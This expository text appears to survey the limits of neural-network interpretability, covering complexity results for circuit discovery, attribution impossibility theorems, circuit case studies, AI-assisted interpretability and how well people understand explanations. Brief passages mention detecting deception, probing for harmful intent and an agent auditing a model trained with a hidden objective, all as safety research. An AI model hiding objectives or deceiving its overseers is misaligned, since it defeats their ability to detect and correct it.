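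One example is an experiment on mice preparing to move. Activity in both halves of a brain region predicted the coming movement. Each half might have maintained this activity by itself, the two might have been redundant copies, or each might have depended on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse had to move. The results suggest that either half can maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would have left more than one explanation possible.

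Hu and colleagues also recommend checking what stays the same across networks. They cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent as training went on and models grew, while the components that carried it out changed. Similarly, autoencoders trained separately on the same model may find different features that span the same region of activation space. If a researcher trains five networks from different random seeds and finds the same algorithm in different neurons each time, an explanation of the algorithm can leave out the neuron numbers. It will be shorter and apply to all five networks, but anyone who wants to disable a step in one of them must still find the neurons responsible.

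## How much work does finding an explanation take?

A short explanation may exist but take more work to find than anyone can do. Computer scientists have proved how this work can grow with the size of a network, and interpretability researchers have reported how much it took, or would have taken, to explain how networks do particular tasks.

### When searching is hopeless in general

Suppose a researcher wants a set of 20 neurons, out of 100, that can do a task without the rest. There are about $5\times10^{20}$ such sets, and testing a billion of them per second would take 17,000 years. A cleverer method might avoid most of the tests. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if it has a fast method, meaning one that solves every case of size $n$ in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for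 which anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. Researchers have identified thousands of NP-hard problems but have never found a fast method for any of them. Most believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used this theory to test the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to explain than neural networks. For models that take yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no decision, they asked how much computation it takes to answer questions about a single decision.

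Explanations of a linear model's decisions are easy to find because we can rank the facts by how much each one counts. For example, a bank might give an applicant 3 points for a steady income, 2 for a long-held job and 1 for savings, and approve anyone with at least 4 points. An applicant with all three has 6 points. To find the fewest changes that would reverse the decision, we remove the facts worth the most points first. Without the income she has 3 points, so one change is enough. To find the smallest set of facts that guarantees approval, we add facts in the same order. Income and job together give 5 points, so she is approved with or without savings. In a neural network, we can't rank the facts this way because the effect of one can depend on all the others.

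| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the fewest changes that would reverse it? | Tractable | Tractable | NP-hard |
| Do these facts guarantee it, whatever the others are? | Tractable | Tractable | As hard as NP-hard problems |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-hard | Tractable | Harder still |
| How many possible inputs with these facts get a yes? | Tractable | Hard exactly, but easy to approximate | Hard even to approximate |

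Explanations are hardest to find for neural networks, as expected, but neither of the two simpler models is easiest on every question. Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision tree's decision is NP-hard, despite the reputation of decision trees for transparency. The difficulty comes from requiring the smallest set, because the facts that a tree checks on its way to a decision always guarantee that decision, and anyone can read them off the tree.

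Barceló and colleagues also gave a reason to think that finding the fewest changes gets harder with depth. Under a further unproven assumption, it is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, when the weights have limited precision. They do not claim to measure interpretability itself, because they count a computer's steps and people have other difficulties.

### Searching for circuits

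The questions in the table concern a network's inputs, while mechanistic interpretability studies its internals. The most basic question in that field is whether a network contains a circuit, of at most a certain size, that by itself gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that this question is NP-hard too.

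The proof starts from a problem known to be NP-hard, deciding whether a group of people includes a given number who are all friends with one another. For 10 people with 20 friendships between them, the proof builds a network of 32 neurons, with one for each person, one for each friendship and two more. This network has a sufficient circuit of 12 neurons exactly when four of the people are all friends with one another. The circuit consists of the neurons for those four people and their six friendships, plus the two extra neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find groups of friends quickly, so finding small circuits is at least as hard.

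Settling for an approximate answer does not help much. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage the researcher chooses. The 2024 proofs do not rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size. Restricting the search to networks with few layers, or to small circuits, does not make the problem tractable either.

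In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), the same researchers worked through many more questions of this kind:

| Question about a network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| What is the smallest circuit that gives the network's answer on one input? | NP-hard, and hard to approximate |
| What is the smallest circuit that gives its answer on every input? | Harder still |
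| Is there a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer? | NP-hard, and hard to approximate |
| Is there a small set whose activations, patched in from another input, carry over that input's answer? | NP-hard, and hard to approximate |
| How many sufficient circuits of a given size are there? | Harder than finding one |
| Can removing any combination of neurons from a given list change the answer? | Tractable if the list is short |
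| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Tractable |
| Which circuit gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without? | Tractable for one input |

The last question in the table is a relaxed version of the first. Adolfi and colleagues call its answer a quasi-minimal circuit. A simple way to find one is to remove neurons one by one until the network's output changes, then put the last one back. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs of the network. The researcher learns that the restored neuron is indispensable to the circuit, but not whether the others are.

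Many practical methods work much like this. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues published ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a network's connections and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output. Adolfi and colleagues point out that such a quick method is unlikely to find minimal circuits but suits quasi-minimal ones. This would explain why automated searches find circuits that look right on the test inputs but contain superfluous parts and sometimes fail on other inputs.

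The theorems also bear on the argument that neural networks should be easy to understand because researchers can read and change everything inside them. Potts and several of Park's critics relied on this argument, which Adolfi and colleagues consider overstated. Full access makes each experiment easy to run, but the theorems concern the number of experiments needed, which can grow so fast that the ease of each one makes little difference.

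### Scores that don't answer the question

If looking for a circuit would take too much work, someone may settle for an attribution method, which scores each feature of an input by its contribution to the output. Two popular methods are SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The scores are often practical to compute, but they may not provide the information the user wanted.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that their designers regard as virtues. A method is complete if the scores for an input $x$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data:

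$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

A method for scoring features is linear if, whenever a model adds up the separate effects of its features, the method gives each feature the score it would get by itself.

The problem arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose a lender's model uses only credit scores and gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval, compared with 40% for the average person. Completeness requires the credit score's attribution to be the difference, +20 percentage points. The attribution is the same whether the model's curve rises or falls at the applicant's score, as long as the curve passes through 60% there and still averages 40%, so it doesn't show whether a higher score would help her.

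The main theorem extends this to models with many features. Take any two ways in which the output might respond to one feature near a given input. If the class of models is rich enough, it contains a model of each sort with the same attribution. A test that uses only the attribution must then treat both models alike, which gives

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case rates of correctly recognising each kind of model, and a coin toss does as well as the test. The theorem applies to ordinary neural networks because they are rich enough, but not to linear models.

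The scores could still work well on most networks that people train without contradicting the theorem, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of several datasets and checked whether the scores could be used to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour close to the input sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

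A precise question takes little work to answer directly. To find out whether a higher credit score would help, someone can run the model on several higher scores and look at the results. Users often infer more from attributions than they support. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that wrongly inferred from attribution scores near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival.

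*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that standard attribution can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and that scoring groups of features together avoids the problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes many popular methods for giving importance to variables with no statistical link to the thing being predicted. For example, a model might subtract the brightness of a room from the brightness of a skin lesion. The room's brightness has nothing to do with the disease, but the model uses it. Whether a high score for it is a mistake depends on whether the user is asking about the disease or the model.

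### Worst cases and trained networks

An NP-hardness theorem rules out a fast method that works on every network. The proofs use networks that encode puzzles about friendships, and nobody has shown that training produces similar networks. Planners and chip designers solve large NP-hard problems every day because their cases have structure that good methods exploit.

The same approach may work for finding circuits. For one input, finding a small sufficient circuit is in NP, so researchers can translate it into a logic problem and give it to the solvers that engineers use. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. When a circuit must work on every input, even checking a proposed circuit is hard, so researchers cannot use this translation.

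This difference matters for researchers who find circuits by insight. They can check a guessed circuit for one input with a single run of the network, and the theorems don't rule out guessing correctly, but a claim about all inputs can't be checked so quickly. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why explanations that seem faithful on a test set fail on other inputs.

They also acknowledge that trained networks might have a structure that makes good circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far counts against this, since current methods give conflicting results and often miss what they should find. This argument is weaker than the theorems, because a crude method can also fail on an easy problem. Attempts to explain what trained networks do provide better evidence.

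### Naming the right person

The best-studied circuit in a language model handles texts such as "Mary and John visited a shop, and John handed the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Sutter and colleagues used the same task to test alignment maps. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, does it:

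1. Some heads notice at the second "John" that this name has occurred before.
2. At the end of the text, other heads pick up this signal and steer later heads away from "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, replaced one head's output along one path with its output for a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell. This identified the name movers. They then looked for the heads that influence the name movers, and so on back towards the input. They also tested each group's supposed job. When they simulated a name mover attending to a name, that name was among the head's top five suggestions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

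The full circuit is more complicated than the three steps, with 26 heads in seven groups. Two of the groups provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Another group makes the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Backup name movers do little until someone disables the ordinary ones, and then take over. These backups make ablation less reliable, because removing an important head may change the output very little.

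Wang and colleagues said a circuit should do the task as well as the whole model, include everything the model uses for the task and contain nothing irrelevant. Run by itself, their circuit kept 87% of the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one, but it failed the hardest tests for missing parts. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers. Removing any one of these after the first did little harm, but removing them all made the model unable to do the task.

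The result also depends on what counts as success. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, though the right name's probability averaged only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the task, probably because it counted an answer as correct only if the right name was more probable than every other word. The circuit explains the choice between the two names, but predicting when the model will output some other word requires a further explanation.

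Later work raised more doubts. In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that measured faithfulness, including that of this circuit, depends heavily on how the experimenter removes the rest of the model. The same year, Jatin Nainani and colleagues tested the model on sentences in which both names occur twice. A model following the three steps should do poorly on these, because removing every repeated name leaves nobody to receive the drink. The model still did well, using largely the same heads. So the original researchers had found the right parts, but their simple description of the algorithm wrongly predicted how the model would do on these sentences.

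Once researchers know what a circuit looks like, finding a similar one takes less work. On another task, in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year, the ACDC algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and all 68 belonged to a circuit that people had already found by hand. People still had to work out what the connections were for.

### Two accounts of addition

Language models aren't trained only to add, and the tidy account of the modular addition network doesn't carry over directly to how they add ordinary numbers. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models use a "bag of heuristics". They found that a small share of neurons mattered for arithmetic, and that each of these responds to a simple pattern and promotes the answers that fit it. One neuron might respond when a number lies in a certain range, and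 another when the result has a certain last digit. Together, these neurons promote the correct answer most strongly, though none of them finds it alone.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave a more orderly account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 37 sits at 0.7 of a turn and 45 at 0.5. Adding the two gives 1.2 turns, the same position as 0.2, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle with period 100, 0.37 and 0.45 of a turn add up to 0.82, the position of 82. Patching parts of the helix changed the models' answers as expected if they add this way.

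Both teams examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in networks doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The accounts are also compatible. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 7 follows a heuristic on the first account and detects a position on the circle with period 10 on the second. The helix describes how the models store numbers, while the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not work out exactly how the neurons turn two helices into a third, and a list of heuristics might be the best available explanation of that step.

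The helix account is short, but it suggests that the models add more reliably than they do. The heuristics account helps explain mistakes, since an answer goes wrong when too few heuristics support it, but it includes too many heuristics for anyone to keep in mind. After two careful studies of basic arithmetic, researchers still have no account that is both short and detailed enough to predict which sums a model will get wrong.

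### Why the search for facts stopped

Factual recall proved harder to explain. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model with 2.8 billion parameters retrieves the sport an athlete plays. They chose a favourable case, with about 1,500 athletes, three sports and easily checked answers.

The outline was fairly easy to find. The first layers combine the pieces of the athlete's name. A handful of early feed-forward layers then add information about the athlete, including the sport, at the last token of the name. Later, attention heads move the sport to the end of the text, where the model uses it. This outline lets us make useful predictions, such as that patching in the activations from another athlete's name, taken after the lookup, should make the model give that athlete's sport.

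The team then tried to explain the lookup, which they had narrowed to about 50,000 neurons in five layers. The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect a first name together with a surname and directly output facts about that person. Their experiments ruled out this one-step lookup, because later layers relied on the output of earlier ones. They also considered whether early layers scramble the names into patterns that are easy to tell apart, which later layers then look up. They did not find a full explanation that they could confirm.

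They stopped partly because they came to doubt there was more to find. A network that adds can use a rule, and a rule has steps that someone can discover. Nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so a network has to memorise the connection, and a person may not be able to make sense of the numbers between the name and the sport. The team suggested treating the lookup as a single unit, learning what goes in and what comes out without explaining how each fact is stored. Their experience suggests that researchers can save effort by asking early whether a task follows a rule.

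### Tracing one prompt at a time

The projects so far each took a research team and covered one narrow task. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that starts from a single prompt and can, in principle, be applied to any prompt. Its product is an attribution graph, a diagram of how features inside the model lead to one particular output. Building one takes several steps:

1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It imitates the model's feed-forward layers using features that are easier to interpret, and a feature found in one layer can contribute to the output of all later layers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of features for "Michael Jordan" and "sport" that combine into one for a discussion about basketball.
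2. For one prompt, they substitute the transcoder for the feed-forward layers, keep the attention patterns as they were and add a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. With these held fixed, a computer can calculate how much each feature contributes to the next.
3. The computer discards features that hardly affect the output.
4. A person labels the remaining features, groups similar ones and works out what the graph shows.
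5. The researchers test this reading by changing the features in the original model.

Claude 3.5 Haiku used features for Texas to produce "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path estimating the sum and another computing its last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The graph therefore predicted what would happen inside the model better than the model's own explanation did.

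Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding a graph took a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. If every attempt took three hours, each success would take about twelve hours of work. The researchers chose the prompts and judged their own satisfaction, so the success rate might be lower for prompts someone else picked at random.

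These hours also yield less of an explanation than they seem to. A graph covers one prompt, so a claim about a whole behaviour requires many graphs or separate experiments. The graphs don't explain why attention heads attend to particular positions, which is what the name-mover circuit is about. The correction for the transcoder's errors can also hide part of the mechanism. However, most of the work of training the transcoder is done only once, and later prompts can use the same features.

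### Is complete understanding worth the price?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority in 2025, partly because of results that Lewis Smith and colleagues reported in March. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages. A simple linear probe on the model's activations worked very well, even on kinds of messages it had not seen in training. Probes that used the autoencoder's features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar messages. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

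The experiment was a fair test of a practical use, but it doesn't show that the features are useless. To train a probe, someone must know in advance what to look for and supply labelled examples. Autoencoders might still help people discover things they hadn't thought to look for, which the experiment didn't measure.

In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues described a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where they gave up the aim of fully reverse-engineering networks. They proposed starting from a problem that matters for safety, finding a task on which progress can be measured, and trying the simplest method first, even if that is only questioning the model or reading its written reasoning. Their main argument was that a team without feedback can spend years on an elegant decomposition and not find out whether it helps with anything.

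In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for something like an MRI scan for AI, which could reveal deception or other flaws even if nobody knew beforehand which flaw to look for. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

Supporters of pragmatic and ambitious interpretability disagree mainly about dangers that nobody has yet seen. A purely pragmatic programme could miss a new problem, because measurable tasks have to concern known ones. But without such tasks, researchers in an ambitious programme have trouble telling whether they are getting closer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, include both approaches among six research orientations with different trade-offs, and consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for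 the failures that behavioural tests miss. The record described here favours the pragmatic approach for a project lasting months, but it is weaker evidence about what a decade of work might achieve.

### Handing the work to AI systems

Much of the human effort goes into reading examples and writing labels, which language models can do. In 2024, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, estimated that their method could label 1.5 million autoencoder features of GPT-2 for about $1,300, or less than a tenth of a cent per label, compared with around $200,000 for earlier methods. No laboratory could afford to pay people to write that many labels, and the audits by Cammarata and his colleagues would hardly be possible without automation.

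Labelling is also one of the easy problems in theory, because finding the neurons that respond to one set of texts and not to another is tractable, and a label does little more than describe those texts. It's harder to find out how thousands of labelled parts produce a behaviour, and reducing the work of labelling doesn't change that.

AI agents can also do some of this work by forming hypotheses and running experiments. In July 2025 Anthropic described an agent that used conversations and interpretability tools to look for a hidden objective researchers had trained into a model. Working alone, it succeeded in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the results of many parallel investigations, success rose to 42%. So computing power can replace some of a researcher's time, but someone who doesn't already know the hidden objective still has to decide which of the agents' findings to believe.

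The amount of work also depends on how often an explanation can be reused. Sawant and Krejčí describe the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits, and warn that if it is false, researchers would have to start the search again for every model. Small changes in training can lead to different methods, as with the clock and the pizza, so a researcher with a new model should at least check that an old explanation still holds. Checking takes much less work than discovery when the experiments already exist as code that an agent can run.

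Measuring how much work agents save is harder than it looks, because they have already read the published findings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes GPT-5's description of the circuit for naming the recipient, which gives the names of its main groups and the numbers of individual heads. The description cites published results and tutorials for these details, so an agent could appear to discover the circuit when it is only remembering it. The description also wrongly credits Anthropic with work done mostly at Redwood Research, and it says the middle heads suppress the wrong name in the output, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they redirect the name movers' attention. A fairer test would use a circuit that no agent can have read about, but people usually have to establish the right answer first, which takes as much work as it did before agents.

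## Can people grasp and use the explanation?

Readers may be unable to use a correct explanation. It may be too long to follow, rely on concepts they lack, or feel clear without helping them predict anything. These problems need different remedies. Shortening an explanation won't help if readers don't know its concepts, and people rarely ask for help with an explanation that already feels clear.

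### Proofs that nobody can read

In any group of six people, there are either three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Six people form 15 pairs, so a computer can prove this by checking all $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ patterns of who knows whom. A short argument also proves it. Pick one person, Ann. Of the other five, there are either three she knows or three she doesn't. Suppose she knows three. If any two of those three know each other, they and Ann all know one another. If no two do, the three are all strangers. The other case works the same way. Unlike the computer check, the argument also lets a reader see why the same reasoning fails for five people, because Ann might know two of the other four and not know the other two.

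For some theorems, people have only the long kind of proof. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any flat map, with no two neighbouring countries the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 in three steps:

1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible.
2. Show that this map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a certain list.
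3. Show that each arrangement on the list can be swapped for a smaller one, so that any four-colouring of the smaller map leads to a four-colouring of the original. The original map then didn't need five colours after all.

A country with three neighbours is an easy case. Remove it, colour the rest of the map, put it back and give it the colour its neighbours don't use. The hard case is a country with five neighbours. If exactly three countries meet at every corner, and we count the surrounding sea as a country, then the numbers of neighbours $n_i$ satisfy

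$$\sum_i (6 - n_i) = 12$$

so every map has a country with five neighbours or fewer. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that dealt with these few cases directly, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours. Appel and Haken got around it with a list of nearly 1,500 larger arrangements, which took a computer more than a thousand hours to check.

In 1997 Neil Robertson and colleagues published a similar proof with 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a proof-checking program, Coq, verified every logical step. The verification removed nearly all remaining doubt, but it didn't make the proof easier to understand. A reader can remember the proof's three steps, but not why all 633 arrangements pass the test.

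A much longer proof settled a problem about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. Ronald Graham had offered $100 for a proof of whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither group contains a triple. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The first half is easy to check because a successful division fits on a few pages. For the second half, they had to rule out about $10^{2355}$ divisions. Symmetry and clever searching cut these to about a trillion cases, and the proof took up 200 terabytes. Nothing in it explains why the limit is 7,825.

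### Certainty without understanding

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston wrote that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof arose because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. He compared this to people who first get to use a computer, print out a long table of primes and realise that a table wasn't what they wanted. Similarly, a complete trace of her heating in January doesn't give the homeowner the understanding she wants.

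A 200-terabyte proof counts as an explanation by some standards but not others. It shows that the result had to hold, which is roughly what Hempel asked of an explanation. But it doesn't give anyone a mental model, because nobody can use it to work out what would happen with three groups of numbers instead of two. Heule and Kullmann defended such proofs in *The Science of Brute Force* (2017), arguing that for questions of safety a trustworthy answer can matter more than understanding. This is reasonable when people can state the question exactly. A railway engineer who needs to know that two signals can never both be green doesn't need to understand the proof if the guarantee is sound. Understanding matters more when people don't yet know which questions they will need to ask.

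Explanations of AI systems also face a limit on length, because too much information overwhelms users (Sarkar, 2022, *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*). The larger the model, the more an explanation of a given kind has to leave out. But Sarkar notes that people explain themselves to one another without describing their brains. For example, a boy who ate his brother's dessert can tell their mother that his brother stole his sausage first. This satisfies her because she only wants to know why he didn't leave the dessert alone. Similarly, someone who asks why a model gave one answer instead of another may only need to know what made the difference, and that explanation needn't be longer for a larger model.

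### Alien concepts

Even a one-sentence explanation of a model is useless if it refers to a property that nobody can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a model uses with the concepts people have. People can learn some of the model's concepts that they don't already have, with effort or a good translation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it affects what the model computes but people can't understand it at all.

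Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism comes in two versions. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, given enough time, concise explanations and aids such as external memory; in the weak version, they can understand most of it. Both versions apply only to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class". They think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak version is true, but they offer no argument that either one is.

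Ayonrinde and Jaburi also don't define the class of intelligences. If it included only those that people can understand, the strong principle would be true by definition and wouldn't help anyone decide whether to study a particular network. The weak principle depends on how we measure "most". They suggest the share of variance explained, but this could be high even if people couldn't understand the rare behaviours that matter for safety.

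Some evidence suggests that machines and people share many concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it had learned by playing against itself and had never seen a human game. But the concepts it shares with people may not be the ones that make it play better than any person.

### Could people understand anything?

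The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no explanation is permanently beyond people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with a pencil and enough paper is a universal computer, because they can follow any program step by step.
3. Minds work by computation, so when another mind understands something, it is running some program.
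4. A person could therefore run that program too. Minds differ in speed and memory, but people can add to both with machines.
5. People can also create new explanations and criticise them, on any subject. Deutsch calls them universal explainers.
6. So people can understand anything that any other mind can.

The first premise is a basic result of computer science, and the second is plausible given unlimited paper. The third is widely held but disputed. The main difficulty is the fourth step, because a person can run a program without understanding it. At one operation per second, a person would need about 4,400 years to compute a single token of the 70-billion-weight model mentioned earlier, and would still not know why the model produced it.

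Deutsch could reply that the person should run a different program, the one a mind runs when it understands the model. But that program might need more time than anyone has, or might have to combine more parts at once than working memory can hold. Paper and computers can store the parts but may not help a person see how they fit together. Computers gave mathematicians the speed and memory to prove the four-colour theorem, but Thurston thought people still wanted to understand the proof.

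The fifth premise is also hard to test. Noam Chomsky has remarked that rats can't learn a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, and he suspects that people have limits of their own. Deutsch thinks people are different in kind from rats, and the success of science gives that view some support. But the successes are all explanations people managed to find, so we can't infer from them whether there are others they can't find.

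Even if Deutsch is right that people could learn any concept given enough time, a researcher with a three-year grant can't use one that takes a thousand years to learn. We need experiments to find out how quickly people can learn a machine's concepts.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach AlphaZero's chess concepts to four of the world's best players, all current or former world champions. They first had to find concepts worth teaching:

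1. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it chose with those along worse ones, and looked for a direction in the activations that separated the two. Each such direction was a candidate concept.
2. For each candidate, they collected positions in which the concept seemed to guide AlphaZero's plan. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
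3. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four per concept. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

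| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero moved it to a different square first, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move exposed Black's king. A few moves later White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally avoid, and still come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. One comment on the concept was that it was useful but "not natural".

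All four players improved, but the evidence is thin. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because these counts imply a standard error across concepts of at least about 0.32. At 0.32, the gain would still be statistically significant but much less certain. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves, though they think this less likely for such experienced players. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions would have helped to settle this. The researchers did make that comparison for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions.

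So people can learn at least some concepts they didn't already have, but the study can't show what share. The researchers discarded most candidates before any person saw them, and taught the rest to people with exceptional talent and decades of practice. The researchers also found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common, so a grandmaster may learn to find the right move without being able to explain how to anyone else.

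### New words for machine concepts

If machines have concepts that people lack, people may lack words for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words. A good word leaves out enough detail to be useful in many situations but is still specific. People can also combine it with other words, as they do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Hewitt et al. also argue that a new word guards against wishful thinking. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. A made-up name would remind readers that what the neuron tracks may differ from what they mean by sentiment.

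Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe a new concept in a sentence or a paragraph of existing words, but they argue for new words because long descriptions are awkward to use and hard to combine. They also reject the idea that machine and human concepts will converge as models improve, because a model that surpasses people will have learned things people don't know. This seems right for chess. But a label makes a concept easier to refer to without making it easier to learn. The words "pin" and "fork" save chess players time because the players have already seen many examples of each.

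In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) put the proposal into practice by adding new words to Gemma, a small language model from Google. They adjusted only the list of numbers that represents each new word, until using the word in a request produced the behaviour they wanted, such as flattery or very short answers. They then asked Gemma what each word meant. To check its descriptions, they replaced the word in the prompt with each description and measured how much of the behaviour remained. Across seven behaviours, the new words produced on average 92% of the intended change, Gemma's longer descriptions 83%, and the best one-word synonym 39%.

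Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers, though few people would guess that "lack" means "brief". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its answers shrank from about 43 sentences on average to about 16. The same request cut the median length of answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Another new word made Gemma use the word "like" much more often. A person could describe that change in a few words, but Gemma's description reproduced only 32% of it. A description that works on a model may therefore mean little to a person, so researchers need to test descriptions on people too.

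### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often overestimate how well they understand how things work. In a 2002 study, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and often fell further after a question that required knowing how the device works, such as how to pick a cylinder lock. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, for procedures such as baking, and for the plots of films.

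The illusion was strongest for devices with many visible parts, perhaps because people mistake seeing the parts for understanding how they work. A clear diagram of a network's circuit could have the same effect. Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) found a similar illusion with SHAP, the attribution method described earlier. People without technical training thought they understood a model after studying its SHAP scores, but became less sure once they had to answer questions about it. So asking readers whether an explanation is clear is a poor test of whether it works.

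### Can people predict the model?

A better test is simulatability, which researchers usually measure in one of two ways. In forward simulation, people predict a model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input.

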